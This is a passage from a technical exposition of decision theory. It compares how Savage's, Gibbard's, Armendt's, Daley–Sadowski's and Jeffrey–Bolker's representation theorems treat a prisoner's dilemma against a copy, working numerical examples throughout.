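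These constraints leave one free parameter, the probability a that the copy always cooperates. The copy then does what the agent does with probability 0.9 − a, does the opposite with probability 0.3 − a, and always defects with probability a − 0.2. Since no probability can be negative, a can be anything from 0.2 to 0.3.

| Always cooperates | Does what the agent does | Does the opposite | Always defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
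|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 | $2.70 | $2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | $2.70 | $2.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.10 | $2.70 | $2.20 |

Changing the payments doesn't narrow the range. Suppose the agent receives x dollars if the copy cooperates and y if it defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.9x + 0.1y and defecting is worth 0.3x + 0.7y. Even if the payments differ between the two acts or include side bets on what the copy does, a appears in neither formula, so no choice she could face in playing the game depends on a.

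To find a, one would have to offer her a ticket that pays $1 only if the copy always cooperates, and see whether she values it at 20 cents, 30 cents or something in between. But she performs only one act, so nobody could observe how the copy would have responded to the other. Savage's theorem still gives a definite value for a, because the rectangular field assumption requires her to rank this ticket along with every other function. The theorem thus implies that she has an exact opinion on a question that she may never have considered and that makes no difference to her choice.

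In Schipper's example of the canonical space, there are 16 such functions from the four states to the two sums, but 12 of them assign to some state a sum that neither act yields there. He calls these 12 functions incoherent acts. They include both constant acts, since both options pay nothing in one state and $100 in another. In the dilemma there are 4⁴, or 256, functions, but each state allows only two of the four payments, so 16 functions are coherent, and again none of them is constant.

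Coherent acts can still be impossible to perform. One of the 16 acts gives the agent the better payment in every state, as if an adviser who knew the copy's responses were choosing for her. Its value is 4 − 2a, between $3.40 and $3.60, so the adviser's help would be worth between 70 and 90 cents to her. The most she would pay for that help would determine a, but nobody could give her such advice.

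Schipper considers three ways of dealing with incoherent acts: restrict the states, restrict the acts, or accept incoherence. He finds that each limits what an agent's choices can reveal about her beliefs. He restricts the states by keeping only those in which every consequence is available from some act. In the example with identical payments, this removes the states where the copy always cooperates or always defects, and leaves the two where it does what the agent does or does the opposite, which are the match states. With a symmetrical match probability of 0.9, the probability that the copy always cooperates could be anything from 0 to 0.1, and using only the match states sets it to 0. Schipper objects to such restrictions because the agent's behaviour does not show that the discarded states are null, and this objection also applies to using only the match states.

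A probability can also be left open in cases without copies. *Decision Theory* describes a nation that thinks war 10% likely if it arms and 80% likely if it disarms. Disarming is better given war and better given peace, yet arming has the higher value by Jeffrey's formula, −10 against −30. Here too one could use response states, such as "war only if we disarm" and "war whatever we do", and the probability of the second could be anything from 0 to 0.1. But the nation's choice is supposed to affect whether there is war, so a causal theorist can accept a high probability for "war only if we disarm". She will not accept a probability of 0.6 or more for "the copy does what the agent does" if it means that the copy would have acted differently had the agent done so.

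The meaning of "if" matters here because the response states would overlap if it were read as the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. If both players cooperated, "if I defect, the copy defects" and "if I defect, the copy cooperates" would both be true, because the agent did not defect. The same world would then belong both to the state where the copy always cooperates and to the state where it does what she does. Schwarz, in *Overlapping acts*, finds a related fault in using material conditionals to turn Savage's acts into propositions. In his example, an outcome that should have probability 0.8 given an act gets 4/9 instead.

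A stronger conditional says what would happen if the agent acted in a certain way. If nothing she does influences the copy, it would do the same thing whichever act she performed, so only "always cooperates" and "always defects" have positive probability. If she thinks herself equally likely to cooperate or defect, the unequal correlations give "always cooperates" a probability of 0.6 and "always defects" 0.4. Cooperating is then worth $1.80 and defecting $3.40. The four response states can thus represent either ranking of the acts in dollars, but the cooperator's probabilities misstate her beliefs if we read them as opinions about what she could bring about.

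### Gibbard's conditions

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper built causal decision theory on conditionals of this stronger kind, known as counterfactuals. As Dorst sets out their proposal, the expected utility of an act weights each possible result by the probability that it would come about if the agent performed the act. Gibbard (1986), in *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility*, then asked when an ordinary decision table yields this kind of expected utility. James Joyce, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, states the two conditions that Gibbard added to Savage's postulates:

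- Definite outcomes: given any state, the agent is certain, for everything she cares about, whether a given act would bring it about.
- Counterfactual independence: for any act and any state, the agent is certain that the state would obtain if she performed the act exactly when it does in fact obtain.

Savage's formula follows easily from these conditions. Under the first, each act has a single outcome in each state, in every respect the agent cares about. Under the second, the probability that a state S would obtain if she performed an act A equals the state's unconditional probability, P(S). The causal expected utility of A is then the sum of P(S) × u(A and S) over the states, which is Savage's expected utility. A causal theorist can therefore use Savage's theorem as a foundation, but only where both conditions hold.

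When the copy's act is merely correlated with the agent's, the copy's two possible acts meet both of Gibbard's conditions. The two players' acts together determine the payment, and the agent is sure that the copy would act the same way whatever she did. The match states fail the second condition, because if both players cooperate, the copy matches her but would not have matched her if she had defected. Gibbard's conditions therefore exclude the states that let the cooperator use Savage's theorem.

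Gibbard's conditions also change what the theorem achieves, because they concern beliefs, whereas Savage characterised expected utility maximisation by constraints on preferences alone. Joyce welcomes this change, since he thinks it a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire. But he objects that causal decision theory would inherit Savage's constant acts and difficulties with small-world problems, so he bases his own theorem on Bolker's. Skyrms also treats the choice of states as a matter of causal judgment. He thinks Savage's theory gives the right answers to Newcomb's problem, provided we pick states that the acts do not causally influence.

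The probabilities in Gibbard's version must also be the ones the agent has before she learns what she will do. In the running example, she gives probability 0.5 to the copy's cooperating if she were to cooperate. Once she learns that she is cooperating, that counterfactual is true just when the copy cooperates, so its probability rises to 0.9, the same as the evidential probability. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that such a collapse follows from assumptions that classical causal theorists and their critics share. The collapse threatens the distinction between the two rules, but it doesn't favor cooperating here. With 0.9 as the probability that the copy cooperates in both rows, cooperating is worth $2.70 and defecting $4.60.

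### "If I cooperated" under a logical tie

Now suppose that the tie between the agent and the copy is logical, and that the computation they share will in fact return "defect". Whether the copy's act is counterfactually independent of the agent's depends on how we imagine her cooperating.

We might imagine that only the agent's own machine behaves differently, for instance by misfiring after it has finished computing. The copy in the other room still defects, so its act meets the counterfactual independence condition, and Savage's theorem represents her as preferring to defect. Causal theorists usually treat the other player this way.

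If we instead imagine that the computation returns "cooperate", the copy cooperates too. The copy will in fact defect, but it would not if the agent cooperated, so the copy's act fails the condition and cannot serve as a state. The response state "the copy does what the agent does" meets the condition and has probability 1. By Savage's formula, cooperating is then worth $3 and defecting $1, which does not violate dominance.

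Neither supposition fits the case. The first adds a fault that the description excludes, and the second gives a fixed computation a result it does not have, like supposing that a sum has a different answer. The first has the advantage that people often reason about malfunctions and have a fair idea of what would follow from one. The second seems closer to what the agent is deliberating about, since she is deciding what her computation returns and has no say in whether her machine misfires. But anyone who adopts the second needs an account of how to reason from an impossible supposition, and Savage's theorem doesn't provide one.

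Gibbard's two conditions mention counterfactuals, not causes, so what they support depends on what "if I cooperated" means. They support causal decision theory if it means that only her machine changes. If it means that the computation changes, they support cooperating, which is the verdict that logical decision theory is meant to give.

The second condition requires certainty, so an agent who is unsure how to take the supposition does not meet it for the copy's act. She could still use the response states. Let w be her probability that the copy's act would change with hers, and let her divide the rest equally between "always cooperates" and "always defects". Cooperating is then worth 1.5 + 1.5w and defecting is worth 3 − 2w, so she should cooperate when w exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. However, a state is supposed to describe the world, and uncertainty about how to understand a sentence probably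 does not belong in such a description.

### Writing the act into the consequence

The cooperator could instead keep the copy's two acts as states and describe the consequences more fully, as Joyce does by treating each outcome as the conjunction of an act and a state. In the example with identical payments, "$3 after cooperating" and "$3 after defecting" would then be different consequences, so the two acts would be different functions.

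This alone does not represent her preference. If she cares only about dollars, both consequences have a utility of 3, the copy's cooperation has the same probability in both rows, and both acts are still worth $1.50. In the original dilemma, one can reproduce her values of $2.70 and $1.40 only by adding $1.20 to the utility of each consequence of cooperating and subtracting $1.60 from the utility of each consequence of defecting. She would then appear to like cooperating for its own sake, which the example rules out.

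The finer consequences also prevent the agent from applying dominance. Dominance requires a ranking of consequences that doesn't depend on how she ranks the acts she is considering, and Savage gets this ranking from constant acts. But no act could yield "$3 after cooperating with a copy that cooperates" in a state where the copy defects. With two states and four consequences, there are again 16 functions from states to consequences, but only four make sense, and none of those four is constant.

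No choice would ever violate dominance if one dropped the constant acts and stipulated utilities for the new consequences. Suppose someone can take an envelope containing $5 or an envelope containing $3, with no copy involved, and takes the $3. If her consequences include which envelope she takes, she may value "$3 from the left-hand envelope" above "$5 from the right-hand one" without breaking any rule, and so she is excused on the same grounds as the cooperator.

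## Theorems in which the probabilities depend on the act

One way to represent the cooperator is to keep Savage's states and consequences but give each act its own probabilities over the states. If P_f is the probability measure for act f, and f(s) is the consequence of f in state s, the value of f is

P_f(s1) × u(f(s1)) + … + P_f(sn) × u(f(sn)).

If the states are the copy's two acts and utilities are in dollars, the formula fits both agents in the running example. The cooperator assigns probability 0.9 to the copy's cooperating when she evaluates cooperating and 0.1 when she evaluates defecting, while the defector assigns 0.5 in both cases. In the example where both acts pay the same in each state, the acts are a single function from states to consequences, so the formula covers the example only if the probabilities are attached to what the agent does.

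However, the formula rules out very little. Depending on the probabilities, cooperating can be worth anything from $0 to $3 and defecting anything from $1 to $5. In general, the formula fits any ranking in which each act is worth some sure sum between its worst and best payments. Such a theory therefore has to explain where the probabilities come from.

An agent's probabilities can depend on the act for reasons other than evidence. In maxmin expected utility (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1989), the agent has a set of probability measures and evaluates each act by the measure that gives it the lowest expected utility. If her probabilities that the copy will cooperate range from 0.1 to 0.9, she uses 0.1 to evaluate a bet that it cooperates and 0.9 to evaluate a bet that it defects, although she doesn't think her betting is evidence of anything. In *Twisting the truth*, Kovach (2020) axiomatises wishful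 thinkers, who give too much weight to states in which something they already own pays well. Such a person might grow more confident that the copy will cooperate after being given a ticket that pays if it does.

### When probabilities and utilities both vary

Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, observes that act-dependent probabilities violate Savage's postulates if the utilities stay fixed, but he sees no good reason to keep them fixed. An employee who works harder makes a profit more likely, but the extra effort also lowers her utility. If each act has its own utility function u_f as well as its own probabilities, the two kinds of dependence can cancel out, so that the preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

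The dilemma gives a small example. Both descriptions in the table fit the defector.

| Description | Act | Probability that the copy cooperates | Utility if it cooperates | Utility if it defects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities for both acts | Cooperate | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.50 |
| | Defect | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 90% match | Cooperate | 0.9 | 2 | −3 | 1.50 |
| | Defect | 0.1 | 12 | 2 | 3.00 |

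In the description with a 90% match, the agent values money differently depending on how she plays. We can also set the utility of $1.50 at 1.5 when she cooperates and the utility of $3 at 3 when she defects. Cooperating is then worth as much to her as a certain $1.50, and defecting as much as a certain $3, as in the other description. If she evaluates every other act with a probability of 0.5 and utilities in dollars, Savage's theorem represents her whole ranking with a single probability measure.

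Baccelli proves that such adjustments are always possible when an act has different consequences in two states. If we change the act's utility scale so that each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, exactly one probability measure leaves its sure equivalent unchanged, and that measure makes the better consequence more likely. In the table, cooperating is adjusted this way and defecting is adjusted in the opposite direction.

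The defector's entire ranking of Savage's acts doesn't determine whether she thinks the copy will probably match her. Knowing that she values each dollar equally however she plays would rule out the 90% description, but her ranking alone doesn't show that she does. The cooperator's ranking doesn't settle her beliefs either. She may expect a match, or she may give a match a probability of 0.5 whichever way she plays and like cooperating for its own sake.

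Savage's postulates also allow utilities to vary with the state, but this is less of a problem. All such representations agree on how the agent orders consequences, and on how she compares the differences between them, in each state that isn't null. Her choices still don't determine her beliefs, even about what is possible. An agent who is sure that the copy will cooperate makes the same choices as one who thinks that it may defect but doesn't care what she receives if it does. Baccelli concludes, however, that when utilities can vary with the act, an agent's ranking of acts reveals neither her beliefs nor her desires in any useful detail.

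### Influence and correlation

According to Baccelli, the economist Jacques Drèze may have been the first to notice, in 1961, that act-dependent probabilities suit what economists call moral hazard. In decision theory, the term covers any situation where the agent believes her conduct affects which state occurs. For instance, a manager's decisions change the probabilities of the company's possible profits.

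The agent's act does not influence what her copy does. Suppose the copy is replaced with a machine that her act does control. The machine cooperates with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects, and the payments are unchanged. Cooperating is still worth $2.70 and defecting $1.40, because the formula uses the same numbers whether she controls the other player or merely resembles it. But causal theorists now recommend cooperating too.

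Further choices could distinguish the two cases. Suppose a coin toss determines how the agent plays, and we offer her a ticket that pays $1 if the other player matches her. If her act controls the machine, a match is still 90% likely and the ticket is worth 90 cents. If the copy matches her only because they reason alike, the coin toss removes the correlation and the ticket is worth 50 cents. *Subjective Causality in Choice* develops a general method for inferring causal beliefs from behaviour. In one of its examples, a firm's hiring from different pools of workers can show whether it believes education makes workers productive or merely signals ability.

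Drèze and Karni suggested that influence could also help separate beliefs from utilities that vary with the state, because the effort someone puts into making a state more likely indicates how much better off she expects to be in it. Baccelli replies that this isn't enough in general, because effort itself lowers utility. Once utilities include that loss, they may cancel the change in probabilities and leave preferences that satisfy Savage's postulates.

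Effort is even harder to interpret when the agent has a copy. If both acts have the same payments, the cooperator would pay a fee to cooperate and the defector would not. This difference comes from their rules of choice rather than from how much better off each expects to be if the copy cooperates.

### Fishburn's conditional preferences and Armendt's use of them

Peter Fishburn proved a theorem in 1973 about agents who rank prospects under hypotheses. Armendt's *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (1986) uses it to give a representation theorem for causal decision theory. In Armendt's theorem, the agent ranks propositions and lotteries over propositions, both on their own and on the hypothesis that some other proposition is true.

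A conditional preference of this kind differs from a preference for a conjunction. Armendt would much rather have medical insurance, given that he is seriously ill in hospital, than be seriously ill in hospital, given that he has insurance, even though both options combine the same two propositions.

If the ranking obeys eleven axioms, there is a unique probability measure P, and a utility function U that is unique apart from its unit and zero point. For any prospect x and incompatible hypotheses B and C under which she can rank it,

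U(x given B or C) = P(B given B or C) × U(x given B) + P(C given B or C) × U(x given C).

It follows that the utility of an act, with no hypothesis, is the average of its utilities given each state, weighted by the unconditional probabilities of the states. An act also has a utility given that the agent performs it, and even one given that she doesn't. In the running example, these are:

| | No hypothesis | Given that she cooperates | Given that she defects |
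|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | $1.50 | $2.70 | $0.30 |
| Defecting | $3.00 | $4.60 | $1.40 |

For example, on the hypothesis that she cooperates, the copy is 90% likely to cooperate, so defecting would be worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1, or $4.60. She thinks she is equally likely to perform either act, so each act's value under no hypothesis is the average of its values under the two hypotheses.

Defecting is worth more in every column, but the cooperator compares the value of cooperating given that she cooperates, $2.70, with the value of defecting given that she defects, $1.40. The two agents could therefore agree on every number in the table and differ only in which numbers they use to choose. Armendt uses the values under no hypothesis. If an act's value differs from its value given that the agent performs it, Armendt takes the difference as a sign that the evidential formula will go wrong.

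To derive the causal formula, one still needs states that the agent does not influence. Eells had objected that finding them requires subtle causal judgments, and that the theory had no representation theorem. Armendt answers both objections by using the agent's own preferences to identify suitable states. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* names his two conditions:

- Value screening: given any state, the agent values an act the same whether or not she also supposes that she performs it.
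- Existence of consequences: there is a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive consequences such that, given that she performs the act and that a particular state and consequence occur, the act is worth exactly as much as the conjunction of all three.

The copy's two acts satisfy value screening. Given that the copy cooperates, defecting is worth $5 whether or not we also suppose that the agent defects. The match states do not satisfy it. Given a match, joint cooperation and joint defection are equally likely, so cooperating is worth $1.50, the average of the $3 it would bring if the copy cooperates and the $0 it would bring if the copy defects. If we also suppose that the agent cooperates, the copy must cooperate too, and the value rises to $3.

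Joyce is not convinced that value screening identifies the right states, since he finds it hard to see how causality is involved. Armendt can partly answer him with the case of the nation that thinks arming will deter a war. The nation would value arming more on the hypothesis that war is coming than on the hypothesis that it arms and war comes anyway, so "war" and "peace" correctly fail value screening. But they fail because the nation's causal beliefs shape its conditional preferences, and Fishburn's axioms do not require causal beliefs to do this. Armendt himself says that screening often results from causal beliefs but need not always do so.

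Joyce's main objection is to Fishburn's axiom that, for any two incompatible hypotheses, there is one prospect that the agent prefers given the first and another that she prefers given the second. In Joyce's example, one hypothesis is that an asteroid is about to destroy all life on earth, and the other is that there will be a thousand years of peace and prosperity. The axiom requires something that she would rather do given the asteroid than given the peace. Joyce calls acts that can offset any good or evil in this way mitigators, and argues that none exists in this case.

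The axiom causes no trouble in the dilemma itself, because a large enough side bet that the copy will defect would make the agent prefer to play given that the copy defects. But a theorem that represents all her preferences requires the axiom to hold for every pair of hypotheses, including the asteroid and the peace. Armendt calls it "a fairly strong structural condition" and reports that without it the probabilities and utilities may not be unique. Fishburn's theory therefore avoids Savage's constant acts but needs other prospects that may be just as hard to imagine.

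The theory also treats perfect correlation differently from a logical tie. If the agent is certain that its copy's act will match its own but a mismatch is still possible, Fishburn's theorem supplies probabilities conditional on a mismatch, even though a mismatch has probability zero. Under a logical tie, "the agent cooperates and the copy defects" is a contradiction if the algebra of propositions includes the description of the case. Armendt's rule requires every combination of act and state to be consistent, so the copy's acts then cannot serve as states.

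### Magical thinking in prisoner's dilemmas

A theorem about act-dependent beliefs can be stated using only acts that someone could perform. In *Magical thinking*, Daley and Sadowski (2017) take as data whether each player in a group would cooperate or defect in every possible one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an anonymous opponent. They characterise players who behave as if choosing an act made their opponent more likely to choose it too.

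Let r be the payment for joint cooperation and p the payment for joint defection. Defecting instead of cooperating gains x against a cooperator and y against a defector. A player thinks that the opponent will match her for certain with probability α, and will otherwise choose independently. If d is the probability that an independent opponent defects, her two values are

cooperating: αr + (1 − α)[d(p − y) + (1 − d)r]

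defecting: αp + (1 − α)[dp + (1 − d)(r + x)].

In the running example, r is 3, p is 1, x is 2 and y is 1. With α at 0.8 and d at 0.5, the total probability of a match is 0.9, and the values are again $2.70 and $1.40. She cooperates when α exceeds 3/7, that is, when the probability of a match exceeds 5/7.

In the model, players differ in α, and in equilibrium d must equal the proportion whose α is low enough for them to defect. If the values of α were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 44% of players would defect in the running example.

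Daley and Sadowski prove that the model, with a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium, is equivalent to five axioms:

- Invariance: adding the same sum to every payment, or multiplying every payment by the same positive number, changes nobody's choice.
- Continuity: small changes in the payments never turn a strict preference for one act into a strict preference for the other.
- Monotonicity: a player who is willing to defect strictly prefers to do so if x or y increases and neither decreases.
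- Convexity: a player who strictly prefers the same act in two games also prefers it in any game whose x and y are a weighted average of theirs.
- Interplayer sensitivity: a player who defects more readily is also more sensitive to x, relative to y, when she is close to switching.

The last three axioms compare games whose payments have been rescaled so that r is 1 and p is 0. Interplayer sensitivity is unusual because it compares different people. Without it, the formula would still fit each player, but the players might have different beliefs about how α is distributed.

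Each player's α is unique and can be found from her choices in games where x equals y, because her opinion of independent opponents doesn't affect those choices. For example, if r is $3 and p is $1, a player whose α is 0.8 switches to defecting when the gain from defecting reaches $8.

This seems to recover the belief that Baccelli argues cannot be recovered, but it assumes that the payments measure utility. A player with no magical beliefs who got $8 worth of satisfaction from cooperating would switch at the same point. Daley and Sadowski object that this satisfaction would have to vary oddly between games, doubling if the gap between r and p doubled but staying the same however much she gave up by not defecting. That makes the alternative less natural, but only further evidence could rule it out.

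Some of that evidence comes from changing what players know. Shafir and Tversky (1992) found that 37% of subjects cooperated when neither player knew the other's choice. Only about 15% cooperated after learning that the other had cooperated, and almost none after learning that the other had defected. This fits both magical thinking and evidential reasoning, since a player who knows the other's choice cannot hope to influence it, and her act is no longer evidence about it. Reciprocity would predict more cooperation after the other player has cooperated. However, repeated play may reverse the pattern, as Clark and Sefton (2001) found.

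Daley and Sadowski say that evidential reasoning and magical thinking are observationally equivalent in the games the theorem covers. They classify magical thinking as an error because neither player influences the other, but their axioms would also fit a cooperator who avoided that error and treated her act as evidence.

The order of play can distinguish the two explanations. Morris and colleagues (1998) found more cooperation among players who moved first than among those who moved second, even though the second player didn't learn what the first had done. People would behave this way if they thought they could influence only choices not yet made. Evidential reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because an act can be equally good evidence of a past choice and a future one. So at least some subjects seem to have cooperated because they felt they could influence the other player's choice,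 which the cooperator in the running example knows she can't do.

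## How the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem works

Jeffrey treated acts, states and consequences as propositions, each with a probability and a place in the cooperator's preference ranking. Because acts are propositions, a single probability function can represent her beliefs about the copy. She evaluates each act using the probabilities she gets by conditioning that function on "I cooperate" or "I defect".

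### The algebra of propositions

A proposition here is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The agent's propositions form a Boolean algebra, so for any two propositions A and B, the algebra also contains their disjunction "A or B" and the negation of each. It therefore contains a necessary proposition T, true in every world, and an impossible proposition, true in none. The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the impossible one.

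Bolker's theorem also requires the algebra to be complete and atomless. A complete algebra contains the disjunction of any set of its propositions, even an infinite one. In an atomless algebra, one can always make a proposition more specific without making it impossible. For example, "I cooperate" divides into "I cooperate and the copy cooperates" and "I cooperate and the copy defects", and each of these divides further by the result of a coin toss, then by a second toss, and so on without end.

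An atomless algebra contains nothing like Savage's consequences. Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of a consequence. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the swimmer may get cramp and may then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Every proposition in an atomless algebra can likewise be true in different ways, and its value depends on how likely the agent thinks each one is. *Decision Theory* points out that Jeffrey therefore had no need to distinguish desirability from expected desirability, whereas Savage needed one quantity for consequences and another for acts.

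Broome gives an example of such an algebra, built from the points on a line between 0 and 1. Each proposition is a measurable set of points, and two sets count as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of length zero. We can represent the dilemma on this line by treating length as probability.

| Part of the line | What happens | Length | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.45 | Both cooperate | 0.45 | $3 |
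| 0.45 to 0.50 | Agent cooperates, copy defects | 0.05 | $0 |
| 0.50 to 0.55 | Agent defects, copy cooperates | 0.05 | $5 |
| 0.55 to 1 | Both defect | 0.45 | $1 |

A proposition's desirability is the average payment over its part of the line. "I cooperate" is the left half, with an average of $2.70, and "I defect" is the right half, with an average of $1.40. A single point has length zero and so counts as the impossible proposition, which is why no proposition in the ranking describes just one world.

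### The axioms

Let A ≽ B now mean that the agent would like A to be true at least as much as B, with ≻ again for strict preference and ~ for indifference. Two propositions are incompatible if they cannot both be true. Bolker's axioms are:

- Ordering: she can compare any two propositions in the ranking, and her preferences are transitive.
- Averaging: for incompatible A and B, if A ≻ B then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B, and if A ~ B then A ~ (A or B) ~ B.
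- Impartiality: suppose A, B and C are incompatible with one another, A ~ B, she is not indifferent between A and C, and (A or C) ~ (B or C). Then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D incompatible with A and B.
- Continuity: suppose A is the disjunction of a sequence of ever weaker propositions, or the conjunction of a sequence of ever stronger ones. If B ≻ A ≻ C, then from some point on every proposition in the sequence also lies strictly between B and C.

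The dilemma satisfies averaging. The disjunction "I cooperate or I defect" has a desirability of 0.5 × 2.70 + 0.5 × 1.40, or 2.05, which lies between those of the two acts. If she had thought herself 80% likely to cooperate, its desirability would have been 2.44. The axiom is stated without numbers and requires only that the disjunction rank between the two acts.

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, defends averaging with the slogan that no prospect is better than its best realisation or worse than its worst. This is slightly weaker than Bolker's axiom, which places the disjunction of two propositions strictly between them whenever the agent does not rank them equally. A very cautious agent who valued every disjunction exactly as much as its worse disjunct would respect the slogan but violate the axiom.

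The strict version also requires every proposition in the ranking to have a positive probability. If A ≻ B and B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A. Broome reports Bolker's advice to leave out null propositions, which are those the agent gives probability zero.

Continuity prevents sudden jumps in value. For example, the proposition "I cooperate, and at least one of the next n coin tosses lands heads" covers more of "I cooperate" as n grows. If the agent prefers "I cooperate" to some other proposition, then for large enough n she must also prefer the coin-toss proposition to that other one.

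### Impartiality as a test of equal probability

Suppose an employee is waiting to hear which office she will work in. Offices A and B each have a desirability of 2 for her, and office C has a desirability of 5. She gives A probability 0.2, B probability 0.1, C probability 0.1, and the other offices the remaining 0.6. We know that she is indifferent between A and B, and we want to find out from her preferences whether she thinks they are equally likely.

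We can ask how she would feel about learning that her office is A or C, and how she would feel about learning that it is B or C. The desirabilities are

A or C: (0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.3 = 3.0

B or C: (0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.2 = 3.5.

She prefers "B or C" to "A or C". Office C accounts for half the probability of "B or C" but only a third of the probability of "A or C", so her preference shows that she thinks B less likely than A. If she thought A and B equally likely, she would be indifferent.

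The test works just as well with an unpleasant office. Let D be one with a desirability of −4 and a probability of 0.1. Then "A or D" is worth 0 and "B or D" is worth −1. She now prefers "A or D", because the bad office makes up a smaller part of it. This reverses her earlier preference but supports the same conclusion about A and B. Impartiality guarantees that if one such test shows A and B to be equally probable, every other test will too.

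The test can also yield ratios of probabilities. If office A has two floors that she likes equally, and each floor passes the test against B, then A is twice as probable as B. Once a representation exists, one can always divide a proposition in an atomless algebra of this kind into two equally probable and equally desirable parts, by a theorem of Liapounoff's that Bolker used.

Broome finds impartiality partly unsatisfactory because its test relies on the desirability of a disjunction being a probability-weighted average, which is part of what the theorem is supposed to establish. He thinks Savage's P4 has the same fault, because an agent's choice between betting the same prize on two events reveals which she thinks more likely only if she already weighs prizes by their probabilities. Neither theorem is mathematically circular, since the axioms are stated only in terms of preferences. But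 anyone who doubts that a rational agent must maximise expected utility can also doubt impartiality, so the theorem gives her little reason to change her mind.

### Bolker's existence theorem

Bolker proved that if a ranking on a complete, atomless Boolean algebra obeys these axioms, then there are a probability measure P and a signed measure V such that

A ≽ B exactly when V(A)/P(A) ≥ V(B)/P(B).

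A signed measure such as V adds up over incompatible propositions, as a probability measure does, but it can be negative. The desirability of A, Des(A), is V(A)/P(A). The impossible proposition has no desirability because this quotient would be zero divided by zero. Broome treats V as a convenient construction, the product of probability and desirability. In the dilemma, V is 1.35 for cooperating and 0.70 for defecting, which add up to 2.05 for T.

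The mathematics is in Bolker's *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), and his *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) connects it with Jeffrey's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* describes the proof as rather complicated, with no known student-friendly introduction. Deriving the expected-utility formula from the theorem is much easier.

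Let S1 to Sn be incompatible propositions, one of which must be true, and suppose that each is compatible with A. They divide A into "A and S1" to "A and Sn". Since V adds up over incompatible propositions,

Des(A) = [V(A and S1) + … + V(A and Sn)] / P(A).

By the definition of desirability, V(A and S1) equals P(A and S1) × Des(A and S1), and likewise for the others. Dividing each probability by P(A) makes it conditional on A, so

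Des(A) = P(S1 given A) × Des(A and S1) + … + P(Sn given A) × Des(A and Sn).

If A is an act, this is its evidential value.

### Why every partition gives the same answer

The derivation requires only that exactly one of S1 to Sn be true. They can depend on the act, causally or probabilistically, and they don't have to settle everything the agent cares about. One can omit any that are incompatible with A.

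Savage's formula gave cooperating a value of $1.50 when the states were the copy's two acts and $2.70 when they were "the copy matches me" and "the copy differs from me". Jeffrey's formula gives $2.70 under both partitions because, given that the agent cooperates, a match is the same event as the copy's cooperating, which has probability 0.9. For defecting, it gives $1.40 under both partitions.

A partition that doesn't settle the payment gives the same value. Suppose the agent thinks that, if she cooperates, there is a 40% chance that the copy slept badly. Given her cooperation, a copy that slept badly has a 75% chance of cooperating, and a copy that slept well is certain to cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 0.75 × $3, or $2.25, if the copy slept badly, and $3 if it slept well. The weighted average is 0.4 × $2.25 + 0.6 × $3, which is again $2.70.

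So no one has to identify the correct states before applying the theory. But this doesn't answer the causal theorists, because Jeffrey's formula includes the correlation between the two players under every partition.

### What the preferences leave open

Savage's theorem determines the agent's probabilities completely. Bolker's generally does not. Suppose P and V represent a ranking, and define

P′ = cV + dP and V′ = aV + bP.

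By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, P′ and V′ represent the same ranking exactly when three conditions hold:

- ad − bc is positive, which keeps the order of desirabilities the same;
- cV(T) + d = 1, which gives the necessary proposition a probability of 1;
- cV(A) + dP(A) is positive for every A in the ranking, which keeps every probability positive.

Every other representation of the ranking has this form. The new desirabilities are

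Des′(A) = (a × Des(A) + b) / (c × Des(A) + d).

If c is zero, then d is 1, so the probabilities stay the same and only the unit and zero point of desirability change. Any other value of c also changes the probabilities.

For example, suppose a walker cares only whether tomorrow is sunny or rainy. Both descriptions in the table fit her preferences, and setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 turns the first into the second.

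| Description | Probability of sun | Desirability of sun | Probability of rain | Desirability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Second | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.25 | −2 |

The two descriptions agree because she ranks any piece of news by the odds of sun it would give her. The second description triples all these odds, which leaves their order unchanged. Multiplying the odds by any other positive number would also preserve the order, so her preferences are compatible with every probability of sun strictly between 0 and 1.

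Impartiality can't help, because it compares only propositions that the agent ranks equally, and the walker prefers sun to rain. Her preferences do fix some probabilities. If she is indifferent to how a coin lands, "heads" is as desirable as T and has the same probability in every representation. Savage would then ask whether she would rather stake a prize on heads or on sun. According to Broome, Savage's theory determines more because it uses more preferences, including preferences between gambles that the agent may think causally impossible.

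In the dilemma, the same freedom extends to how confident the agent is that the copy will match her.

The probabilities become unique if desirability is unbounded in both directions, meaning that for any number, some propositions have higher desirabilities and others have lower ones. The denominator c × Des(A) + d must always be positive, so c must be zero, since otherwise some very good or very bad proposition would make the denominator negative. Being unbounded in one direction isn't enough, because a suitable transformation turns such a scale into a bounded one.

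Savage's theorem rules out unbounded utilities because of gambles like the St. Petersburg game. With prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, and probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Jeffrey's theory allows unbounded desirabilities because it doesn't let anyone assign probabilities to prizes at will. Broome gives an example in which the value at each point x between 0 and 1 is log x − log(1 − x). This value falls without limit near 0 and rises without limit near 1, but its average over the whole line is 0.

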